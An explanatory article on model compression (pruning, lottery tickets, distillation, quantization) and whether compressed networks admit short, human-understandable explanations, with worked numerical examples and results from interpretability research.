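# Whether pruning, distillation and quantization show that neural networks have short explanations

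## What it means to shrink a network, and what a short explanation would be

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller while keeping most of what it can do. Engineers compress networks to save memory and time, and to run them in places where the originals would not fit, such as the electronics that select events at a particle collider. Compression has also encouraged the idea that if most of a network can be removed without much harm, the computation inside may be simpler than it looks, and a person might be able to understand it. Whether that follows is an open question in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks.

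### Weights, loss and perplexity

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for pieces of text, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and they determine what the network computes. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights as extremely small by current standards. In a dense model, nearly all the weights are nonzero.

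Training adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

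Because perplexity comes from an average, it can hide large errors on rare inputs. Suppose a compressed model matches the original except on one token in a thousand, where its loss is higher by 5. On those tokens, the probability it gives the right answer is about 150 times lower. Yet the average loss rises by only 0.005, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.05. Many kinds of input are each this rare but together make up a sizable share of a model's input, and researchers call them the long tail.

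### Three ways to make a network smaller

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, or removes whole units, ideally ones that contribute little to the output. The share of weights that are zero is the network's sparsity. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so nearby values become identical. Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student usually learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, not just its top answer. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) points out that engineers can combine these methods, for example by distilling a network first and then quantizing the student.

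Redundancy is whatever can be removed from a network without changing its measured behaviour much. It therefore depends on the measurement, so a weight that looks redundant when judged by average perplexity may matter a good deal for some rare input.

### Parts that an explanation can refer to

A single weight means almost nothing by itself, so people who try to explain networks look for larger parts, such as circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, treat a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They search for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task when they freeze every other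 node at its average value. They also check that the task fails when they knock out only the circuit. One of their circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double.

Searching for a circuit is similar to pruning, since both remove parts of a network. But compression is meant to produce a network that takes less compute to run on every task, while a circuit search isolates what the network uses for one task. The search method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), for example, generally makes the network slower to run.

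Neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to express the first network's activations (the values its neurons take on a given input) as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction in the set, called an SAE feature, is active on few inputs and often matches a concept that a person can name.

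An explanation built from such parts also has to be faithful, meaning that it matches the original network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs, while explanatory faithfulness requires the steps in the explanation to match the steps inside the network. For example, two programs that sort lists by different methods always give the same answer, but an account of one would be a false account of how the other works. Distillation raises this problem because it trains the student to copy the teacher's outputs but leaves it free to reach them in its own way.

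### From a smaller network to a short account

The reasoning that leads from compression to understanding has three steps:

1. Most of a network can go with little loss.
2. Its computation is therefore simpler than its size suggests.
3. A person could therefore receive a short account of that computation.

The word "short" matters because some explanation of a network's output always exists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the obvious example, a complete record of every operation the network performs on a given input. Such a record amounts to a proof that the network gives that output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. A short explanation is an account of how a network produces its behaviour that a person can hold in mind and use to predict what the network will do.

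People have long hoped that removing weights from a network would make it easier to explain. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, listed among the benefits of doing so that it could "in some cases enable rule extraction". Three decades later, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* described progress by that route as limited. Even so, Zhang (2026) reports in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that people often expect sparse networks to be easier to interpret, and tests whether they are.

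There is a decent argument that compressing a network helps explain it. Anything that compresses well contains regularities, and much of explaining something is stating its regularities. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the digits 01 repeated a million times, a very long string that one line of code can reproduce and anyone can understand. Gauderis and colleagues add the intuition that the regularities a trained network uses to solve a task often correspond to concepts people use to understand that task. They also cite practical evidence that compression often yields parts people can interpret. If this holds generally, shrinking a network removes unnecessary detail and makes its mechanism easier to see.

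Each part of this reasoning needs its own kind of evidence. Pruning and quantization experiments test whether most of a network can be removed, and audits on rare inputs test whether little is really lost. A successful distilled student shows that some smaller network can produce nearly the same outputs, which is evidence about how hard the task is and only indirectly about how the teacher does it. None of these experiments tests whether the remaining computation is simpler in a way that helps people understand it. That requires comparing circuits and features before and after compression, or training networks to be sparse and trying to read them. Theory can also help by working out when short code has a short proof or a short explanation.

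If most of a network can be removed, then in one sense the network is, almost by definition, simpler than its size suggests. Lavie and colleagues treat a network's compressed size as an after-the-fact indicator of its effective complexity, since it puts an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. If a network that took up 112 billion bits works about as well in 28 billion, then 28 billion bits were enough. But the last step of the argument requires "simple" to mean simple for a person, and a count of bits does not establish that.

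### Fewer weights, fewer bits, fewer things to hold in mind

People who call a compressed network "short" may mean that it has fewer weights, that it takes fewer bits to store, or that a reader has fewer things to keep in mind. A network can become shorter in one of these senses without becoming shorter in the others. Quantization reduces the number of bits but not the number of weights. Pruning reduces the number of weights, but storing a sparse network requires recording the positions of the remaining weights as well as their values. Gao and colleagues note that the space needed for positions grows with the size of the whole network. Recording the positions of a million nonzero weights takes roughly 4.7 million bits if there are ten million possible positions and 11.4 million bits if there are a billion.

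The gap between bits and ideas is wider, as a sorting program shows. Merge sort puts a list in order by splitting it in two, sorting each half by the same method, and merging the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. That sentence explains how the program works. A programmer can turn it into a couple of dozen lines of code, which a compiler turns into a binary file. A compression tool then makes the file smaller and harder to read. The explanation is still one sentence long, and someone who received only the compressed file would be no closer to finding it.

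Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, uses merge sort to distinguish algorithms from programs. The algorithm doesn't specify whether to sort the left half first, the right half first, or both at once, and a program may do any of these. An explanation is short partly because it omits such details, which a compressed binary must include because it still has to run. Seiller says one could insist that a neural network's full sequence of weight matrices is already an algorithm, but that it would be an uninformative one, because an algorithm ought to be a succinct and intelligible description.

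Suzuki and Wang compare the size of a compressed network with how much a person can read. A model with 7 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 28 billion bits. Someone reading English day and night for a year gets through about 4 billion bits, counting 7 bits per character, which overstates the information because English is so predictable. Reading the equivalent of the compressed model would therefore take seven years without sleep, down from 28 years at 16 bits a weight. Suzuki and Wang hold that shortness is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, also ask for compactness but find the compressed networks of their day unreadable. A file that is four or even forty times smaller is still far too long to be the explanation, and is at most a sign that one exists.

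How strongly compression suggests a short explanation depends on what it does to the network's parts. Gauderis and colleagues measure the length of an explanation by adding the bits needed to describe the model's parts and wiring to the bits needed to connect those parts with ideas the reader already has. On their accounting, a more compact version of the model gives a shorter explanation only if it saves at least as many bits on the description as it adds to the interpretation. If merging several clean parts into one muddled part saves 1,000 bits of description but the muddled part takes 1,500 more bits to interpret, the explanation gets 500 bits longer.

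The things a reader must hold in mind are harder to count than weights or bits. Zhang therefore uses the number of nodes in a circuit, which is a natural but rough stand-in. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare three measures of simplicity (the number of entities an explanation posits, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it) and warn that different measures may rank explanations differently. Counting entities is flawed because a very complicated entity counts the same as a trivial one. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow them.

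### What would count as evidence

A high compression ratio is little evidence by itself that a network is readable. We would have evidence that compression makes a network more readable if the compressed network's circuits had fewer nodes than the original's and were just as faithful, or if its neurons and SAE features matched recognisable concepts more often. An account that lets people predict something new about the network would be better still. Gao and colleagues found one for a circuit that counts nested brackets. They predicted from how the circuit works that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and confirmed it. But they trained their networks to be sparse, so although the result shows that a readable sparse network can exist, it doesn't show whether compressing a finished dense network would produce one.

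A circuit can look smaller because it reproduces its network less well, so Zhang compares circuits at matched fidelity. Pruned networks usually get further training to recover their accuracy, and that training changes a network even without pruning. Zhang therefore includes an unpruned network with the same extra training.

Some networks shrink a great deal without becoming easier to read. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) counted the units in an image classifier that respond to recognisable concepts and found that no level of pruning increased the count. Zhang found that circuits in pruned image classifiers contain far fewer weights than circuits in the dense original, but no fewer nodes. These results are evidence against the claim that compression reveals a short explanation. They don't prove that no short explanation exists, since a better way of dividing up the network might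 still reveal one.

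## Pruning and lottery tickets: how many weights a network needs

The simplest way to prune a trained network is magnitude pruning, which ranks the weights by absolute value and sets the lowest-ranked ones to zero. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, so a weight close to zero usually contributes little to the sum. Engineers usually then train the pruned network further, which is called fine-tuning. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, note that this procedure often removes 90% of an image classifier's weights without reducing accuracy.

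Pruning is unstructured if it can delete any individual weight, and structured if it removes whole layers, filters or attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another). *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also describes a compromise, semi-structured pruning, which imposes a fixed pattern such as two zeros in every four weights. Ordinary hardware gains little from irregularly scattered zeros, so structured pruning often speeds a network up more while deleting less (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024, *No Free Prune*).

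### What 90% sparsity saves

Take a network with ten million weights of 32 bits each, which fills 40 MB. At 90% sparsity a million weights survive, and their values fill 4 MB. The file also has to include their positions, and Kumar and colleagues use the standard formula for how many bits those take. For a large network with p weights and sparsity s, picking out one pattern of survivors from all the possible ones takes about

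p × [(1 − s) log₂ 1/(1 − s) + s log₂ 1/s] bits.

At 90% sparsity, the bracket is 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits per original weight. The positions therefore take 4.69 million bits, or about 0.6 MB, and the whole file takes 4.6 MB, 8.7 times smaller than the original. The usual compression ratio, which Kim and colleagues define as 1/(1 − s), is 10 because it leaves out the positions.

| Sparsity | Weights left | Their values | Their positions | Total |
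|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million | 40 MB | none | 40 MB |
| 50% | 5 million | 20 MB | 1.25 MB | 21.25 MB |
| 90% | 1 million | 4 MB | 0.59 MB | 4.59 MB |
| 99% | 100,000 | 0.4 MB | 0.10 MB | 0.50 MB |

As a network gets sparser, recording the position of each remaining weight takes more bits: 2 at 50% sparsity, 4.7 at 90% and 8.1 at 99%. A growing share of the file therefore records where the weights are rather than their values.

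For someone trying to understand the network, a million numbers still remain at 90% sparsity.

### The lottery ticket procedure

If a network works with a tenth of its weights, it seems wasteful to train the other nine tenths. But when researchers took the sparse networks that pruning produced and trained them from scratch, the results were usually less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around this for small networks. Their procedure has five steps:

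1. Give a dense network random starting weights, and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to completion.
3. Delete the smallest of the remaining weights, typically 20% of them.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the smaller network, then go back to step 3, and stop when accuracy falls.

If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, about 51% are left after three rounds, 21% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. The procedure's main output is a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each deleted. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps when trained alone from those same starting weights. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because it happened to draw starting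 weights that train well.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" tested six image classifiers, small even for the time, with between 266,000 and 20 million weights. The tasks were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). On MNIST, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets did at least as well as the full network until 3.6% of the weights remained, or about 9,600. On CIFAR-10, tickets from three small convolutional networks were more accurate than the full networks until about 2% of the weights remained.

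The starting weights mattered as well as the mask. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask for the MNIST network but drew new random starting weights, accuracy began to fall below the original network's with 21% of the weights left, compared with 2.9% when they kept the original starting weights. They also found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, which is evidence against the explanation that winning weights start out close to their final values.

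Early results suggested that this would not extend easily to larger networks. The two deepest of the six yielded winning tickets only when training began with very small steps. Starting weights also mattered less at moderate sparsity. VGG-19, one of the deep networks, still trained to its original accuracy after up to 80% of its weights were removed and the rest were reset to new random values.

### Rewinding to an early training step

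The original procedure fails on larger networks. Frankle and colleagues tried it on standard versions of four deeper image classifiers, and the resulting subnetworks were hardly better than ones pruned at random. For ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes, the subnetwork was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full network and only 0.6 points more accurate than a randomly pruned one.

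Frankle and colleagues fixed this by changing step 4. They reset the surviving weights to their values from a short way into training, rather than from before it, and called this rewinding. Rewinding to 0.8% of the way through training was enough for ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, while ResNet-50 needed about 5.5%. With rewinding, very sparse subnetworks matched the full networks again.

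To find out why, they trained two copies of a network from the same point, with the training examples in different orders. They then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results. If error stayed flat along the line, the order of the examples had made no important difference. At high sparsity, subnetworks matched the full network only when they passed this test, and the larger ones passed it only after some training. So for networks of realistic size, this procedure can't find a winning ticket in the random starting weights alone, and the dense network has to do some learning first.

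Frankle and colleagues also measured how far each kind of pruning could go on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-20, randomly chosen subnetworks could train to full accuracy only if they kept at least 80% of the weights, while subnetworks chosen by magnitude needed 13.4%. In VGG-16, a much larger network, the limits were 16.8% and 1.2%. At the limits for magnitude pruning, VGG-16 kept about 176,000 of its 14.7 million weights, and ResNet-20 kept about 37,000 of its 274,000. VGG-16 could lose a larger share of its weights but still needed almost five times as many, though it was also two percentage points more accurate. High sparsity may mostly reflect how oversized the original network was.

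The procedure has changed little since then. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes removing 20% of the weights per round as typical, and rewinding as the more reliable choice for deep networks. *On the Compression of Natural Language Models* (Damadi, 2021) reviews experiments on BERT, an early language model. They found subnetworks at 40% to 90% sparsity, depending on the task, that could be trained to match the full model. Those subnetworks started from BERT's pretrained weights, so a great deal of learning had already taken place. Damadi shared the old hope that sparse networks would be easier to interpret. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes support for the lottery ticket hypothesis as substantial but not universal, and sensitive to architecture.

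It is still unclear exactly what a winning ticket preserves. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied this in a toy setting where they could read off which feature each part of the network encodes. Winning tickets kept the places where the random starting weights were already close to the final encoding of a feature, and where features interfered little with one another. Choosing what to keep by the distance between the starting weights and the final encoding often gave better tickets than established methods that use only the weights. If the same were true of large networks, pruning would be preserving something that people could understand. But the toy setting comes with readable features, which researchers are still trying to find in real networks.

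### Subnetworks that work without any training

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) found that a mask alone can provide much of the accuracy gained by training. The researchers took masks from trained networks and applied them to the untrained starting weights. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance. A mask from ordinary magnitude pruning raised this to nearly 40%, and a mask that also required each weight to have kept its sign during training raised it to 80%. Replacing the surviving weights with a single constant, positive or negative to match their signs, raised it to 86%.

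Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that masking is a kind of training. Magnitude pruning mostly deletes weights that training was already moving towards zero, so setting them to zero continues that movement. In support of this, they found that pruned networks usually did worse with the deleted weights frozen at their starting values instead of at zero.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) went further and trained only the mask. They gave every weight a score and kept the highest-scoring weights in each layer. They adjusted the scores by the usual training method but left the weights at their random values. From a network with 69 million random weights, they selected 30%, or 20.6 million. This subnetwork classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as a normally trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. The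 full 69-million-weight network reached 78.1% when trained normally. The 73.3% result used random weights that had the same size within each layer and differed only in sign. With weights drawn from a bell curve, accuracy was 68%.

This is evidence for the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs about as well as a trained one, without any weight training. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) gave the first proof, for simple networks in which each layer connects fully to the next. Its construction needed a random network whose size grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and that factor is a million for an error of 0.001.

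*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) reduced the growth to the logarithm of 1/ε. The method builds each weight of the target network by adding up a suitable selection of random numbers. Twenty random numbers have about a million possible selections, so one of the sums will usually be very close to the target weight. Each extra random number doubles the number of selections, so a little more width gives much more precision. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) states that a random network with m weights can approximate any target network with about m/log₂(1/ε) weights, up to a constant factor. For an error of 0.001, that means roughly ten random weights for every target weight.

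Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved a version of the hypothesis for attention, and for transformers (the design behind most language models) without normalization layers. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, experimented with a transformer with random weights and found subnetworks that reached 98% and 92% of the scores of trained models on two translation benchmarks. They used pretrained embeddings (the learned vectors that represent words) to get these scores, so part of the model had been trained.

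In these networks, the information has moved from the values of the weights to the mask, which records which weights to keep. If ten random weights stand in for one target weight, choosing among them takes ten bits, about as many as it takes to write down the target weight to three decimal places. For the ImageNet subnetwork, choosing 30% of 69 million weights takes up to 61 million bits, or 7.6 MB. A computer can regenerate the random weights from a single seed number, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so only the mask and the seed have to be stored. That is much less than the 87 MB that ResNet-34 takes at 32 bits a weight, but everything the subnetwork learned about photographs is in the 7.6 MB of choices.

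Kumar and colleagues make this point about pruned networks in general. They argue that if a pruning method learns its mask from data, the mask is a set of one-bit parameters and belongs in the parameter count. Their effective parameter count is the number of surviving weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the data, which is the number of bits the mask carries about the data. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, this count limits how smoothly a network can fit noisy data. In the ten-million-weight example, a mask at 90% sparsity could add up to 4.7 million bits to the million surviving weights. It is harder to establish how close real masks come to that maximum. For magnitude pruning, Kumar and colleagues assume that they come fairly close, and support this with experiments on networks small enough for them to estimate the mutual information.

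The strong hypothesis also weakens the argument that sparse subnetworks have simple explanations. The proofs cover any target network of the right size, however convoluted its computation, so the existence of a good sparse subnetwork is no evidence that the function it computes is simple. Explaining the ImageNet subnetwork would require describing what its pattern of 20.6 million selected connections achieves, and the connections' random values don't help with this.

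### Pruning language models in one shot

Iterative pruning requires training a network fifteen times or more, which takes far too much compute for a large language model. Researchers therefore turned to one-shot methods, which prune a trained model once without retraining it. Two of the best known are SparseGPT, which Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh introduced in 2023, and Wanda, by Mingjie Sun and colleagues.

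SparseGPT prunes a model one layer at a time. It runs a small sample of text through the model and records each layer's inputs. It then deletes some of the layer's weights and adjusts the rest so that the layer's outputs on those inputs change as little as possible. The method builds on work by Hassibi and Stork, who also adjusted the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion.

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the size of the input activation it acts on, measured over a sample of text. It deletes the lowest-scoring weights feeding each neuron and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose one weight is 2 and its input is typically about 0.5, while another is 0.1 and its input is typically about 50. Magnitude pruning would delete the second weight, but Wanda deletes the first, because it scores the first at 1 and the second at 5. This matters in language models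 because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest.

SparseGPT and Wanda can each remove roughly half of a model's weights. Frantar and Alistarh pruned models with about 175 billion weights to between 50% and 60% sparsity with little increase in perplexity. The increase is larger for smaller models. On LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, Sun and colleagues found that 50% sparsity raised perplexity from 5.7 to 7.2 with SparseGPT, 7.3 with Wanda and 17.3 with magnitude pruning. Even the rise from 5.7 to 7.3 is a noticeable loss on average, since it means that the probability the model typically gives the correct next token falls from about 17.5% to 13.7%.

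So the 90% figures from small image classifiers do not carry over to language models pruned this way. At 50% sparsity, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights keeps 3.5 billion of them. Its size falls from 112 billion bits to 63 billion, of which 56 billion store the remaining values and 7 billion record their positions. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, generally does less harm than pruning for the same saving. Kim and colleagues chose it as their common scale for compression methods because it performed best across the models they compared. They also found that when engineers combine pruning and quantization, models generally do better if the gentler compression comes first, so how much pruning a model can take depends partly on how else it has been compressed.

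### What the deleted weights were doing

A network may still work after losing half its weights for at least three reasons. The deleted weights may have done nothing, they may have done something that other parts of the network could take over, or they may have been needed only during training. People call all three "redundancy", but they have different consequences for an explanation.

Weights that do nothing are the easiest case, because deleting them leaves the computation unchanged, and a good explanation of the original network would have left them out anyway. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) looked for something similar among whole units in image classifiers. They call a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the network's outputs, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other units. A unit can be redundant without being prunable.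 Suppose two units always have the same activity u, and the next layer multiplies one by 5 and the other by −4, so that together they contribute u. Each is redundant because its activity always equals the other's, and a single unit with a weight of 1 could replace both. But deleting just one would leave 5u or −4u, so neither is prunable.

Prunable and redundant units both become more common as networks get wider. In tests on ImageNet, each doubling of width multiplied the measure of prunability by 3.2 to 3.9 and that of redundancy by 1.8 to 2.2. Casper and colleagues measured prunability by deleting units at random, without retraining, and counting how many of the network's answers stayed the same. This is a stricter test than accuracy, which can stay level while individual answers change. Their results are good evidence that some of a wide network's units are idle or duplicated.

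Backup is harder to detect, because a network can lose a working part and show little sign of it. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this in language models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads, which they call retrieval heads, find the right name and raise its score, while others, called copy-suppression heads, lower it. Their measure of success is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

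Gupta and colleagues then disabled retrieval heads and compared how much those heads had been contributing with how much the final score fell. Any difference is repair by the rest of the network, and their accounting splits it up exactly:

harm = lost contribution − relaxed suppression − backup − normalization.

In GPT-2 XL, an older model, disabling the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from the suppression heads pushing down less, 0.51 from other components contributing more, and 0.14 from normalization, a change in how the model scales its final scores. About a third of the repair therefore occurred because the suppression heads had less support for "Mary" to suppress, not because a spare copy took over.

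Repair becomes less effective as models grow. Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of retrieval from each of six Pythia models, all trained on the same data. The smallest, with 410 million weights, recovered to slightly above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion, was still missing 0.38 of the 0.5 logits. The largest model still had some backup, because the harm increased by about 0.3 logits when the researchers prevented selected heads from responding to the damage, but the net effect was much smaller.

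Quantizing the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits produced a similar pattern. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily in between. Pruning half of the attention heads gave more mixed results. When the removed half included many of the important retrieval heads, repair shrank as models grew. When the half was chosen at random, repair stayed near zero and showed no clear trend.

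This may be compatible with SparseGPT, where Frantar and Alistarh found that larger models lose less at a given sparsity, because the two results measure different things. Frantar and Alistarh deleted the same share of weights from every model and measured average performance. Gupta and colleagues did the same amount of damage to one ability and measured how much of it remained. A larger model may well have more weights it can do without, yet lose more of an ability when important ones are removed. The repair results come from a single task with templated sentences, so they don't show how common repair is, but they show that a steady score is weak evidence that the deleted parts were idle. They also make explanation harder, because the remaining heads behave differently after the damage, so an account of the pruned model could be wrong about how the original found the name.

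A network needs some of its weights only while it learns. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks train more easily because they contain more possible winning tickets, but they did not test this. Attempts to train without the extra weights have mostly failed. According to Kumar and colleagues, the most popular methods for choosing a mask before training barely beat random pruning, and simple pruning after training clearly beats them. These methods improve steadily the longer the full network trains before they are applied. Their explanation is that a good mask must contain a lot of information about the data, which the dense network has to acquire by training. Rewinding lets the surviving weights finish training alone from an early step, but researchers still have to train the whole network first to find out which weights to keep. An account of how the trained network runs can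 leave out the weights it needed only for learning, though an account of how it learned should include them.

A sparsity figure alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and retraining makes them harder to tell apart. VGG-16 trained to full accuracy with a random 17% of its weights. Because the weights were chosen regardless of what they did, the 83% removed are very unlikely to have all been idle in the original network. The remaining weights learned to do the task without them, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that they do it in the same way as the original network.

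## Quantization and storage: how many bits a network holds

Pruning experiments measure how many weights a network needs, while quantization experiments keep all the weights and measure how many bits each one needs. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, a 4-bit weight 16, and a 2-bit weight only four. If a network works almost as well with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones, most of the bits in the original file contributed little to its performance.

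### Rounding weights to a grid

The simplest method divides each weight by a scale, rounds the result to a whole number, and stores the whole numbers along with the scale. For example, a neuron might have the weights 0.70, 0.34, 0.24 and −0.12, to be stored as whole numbers from −7 to 7, which fit in 4 bits. A scale of 0.1 turns the largest weight into 7, and the stored numbers are 7, 3, 2 and −1. To run the network, the computer multiplies them by the scale and gets 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. In 2 bits, the same scheme has only −1, 0 and 1, so the scale becomes 0.7 and the three smaller weights all round to zero.

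The scale takes up space too. Groups of about 128 weights usually share one scale (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*), so a 16-bit scale adds an eighth of a bit per weight. Because the scale is shared, one unusually large weight stretches the grid for its whole group and leaves the other weights with few distinct values, so many methods treat such outliers separately.

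Better methods are designed to preserve a layer's outputs rather than its weights. GPTQ, from Elias Frantar, Dan Alistarh and two colleagues, works much like SparseGPT but rounds weights instead of deleting them. It rounds the weights in turn, and after each step adjusts those not yet rounded to make up for the error.

Suppose the neuron's second and third inputs always have the same value, so only the sum of their weights matters. The sum is 0.58, and plain rounding changes it to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. An error-correcting method rounds 0.34 to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the next weight to get 0.28, and rounds that to 0.3. The sum is now 0.6, which is off by 0.02 instead of 0.08. The third weight is further from its original value than with plain rounding, but the neuron's output is closer to its original value.

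### Training with three values

GPTQ is a post-training quantization method, which means it rounds a model's weights after training. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights throughout training, so the network learns to work with coarse values. The best-known example is BitNet b1.58, in which every weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale. The 1.58 in the name is roughly log₂ 3, the number of bits of information in a choice among three options.

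*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes the two parts of the recipe. The first is the scale, which is the average absolute value of the weights, or 0.35 for the four example weights. Dividing by it gives 2, 0.97, 0.69 and −0.34. Rounding these and limiting the results to between −1 and 1 gives 1, 1, 1 and 0. The second is the straight-through estimator, which is needed because rounding has no useful slope for training to follow. The computer keeps a precise copy of each weight, uses the rounded version to compute the output, and updates the precise copy as if there had been no rounding. A weight may need many small updates before its rounded value changes.

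| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| 4 bits, plain rounding | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 bits, with correction | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 bits, plain rounding | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three values, BitNet's scale | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Training at full precision first may produce a better low-bit model than training in low precision from the start. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* cites ParetoQ, which compared models with 1 to 4 bits per weight and up to 8 billion weights. For a fixed training budget, spending about 90% of it at full precision and the rest at low precision worked better than using low precision throughout. This resembles the result for lottery tickets, where a large network also had to learn something before researchers could shrink it.

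### Four bits, two bits and one bit in 2026

Four bits are usually enough. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 76 quantized configurations of models from five families on 11 benchmarks, using only post-training methods. They report the share of its original above-chance score that each model retains. On questions with four options, where guessing earns 25%, a model that falls from 85% to 70% correct retains 45 of its 60 points above chance, or 75%.

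For the Qwen3 family, quantized with GPTQ, they found the following retention:

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Going from 16 bits to 8 causes no measurable loss in performance at any model size. At 4 and 3 bits, large models do much better than small ones, and at 2 bits all of them collapse. The quantization method matters most at 3 bits. Across the models that Zhou, Cao and colleagues tested, going from 4 bits to 3 lowered performance by a median of 43.7 percentage points with plain rounding, 12.7 with GPTQ, and 5.9 with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision.

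The kind of task matters as well. At 3 bits, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights retained 89.5% of its score on commonsense questions but about 77% on questions that need knowledge or reasoning. To explain such differences, Zhou, Cao and colleagues compared the signal in each layer (its output at full precision) with the noise (the error that rounding adds). In decibels, the ratio at the point where an error first enters is

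signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N.

M measures how large the weights are relative to their rounding errors. S measures how strongly the activations on a given task act through the original weights, and N how strongly they act through the errors. M is the same for every task, while S and N vary. In the four-weight example, rounding 0.34 to 0.3 has no effect when the second input is zero, but a large effect when that input is large. So a digit that isn't needed on one task can be needed on another, and benchmark averages can miss worse performance on rare words.

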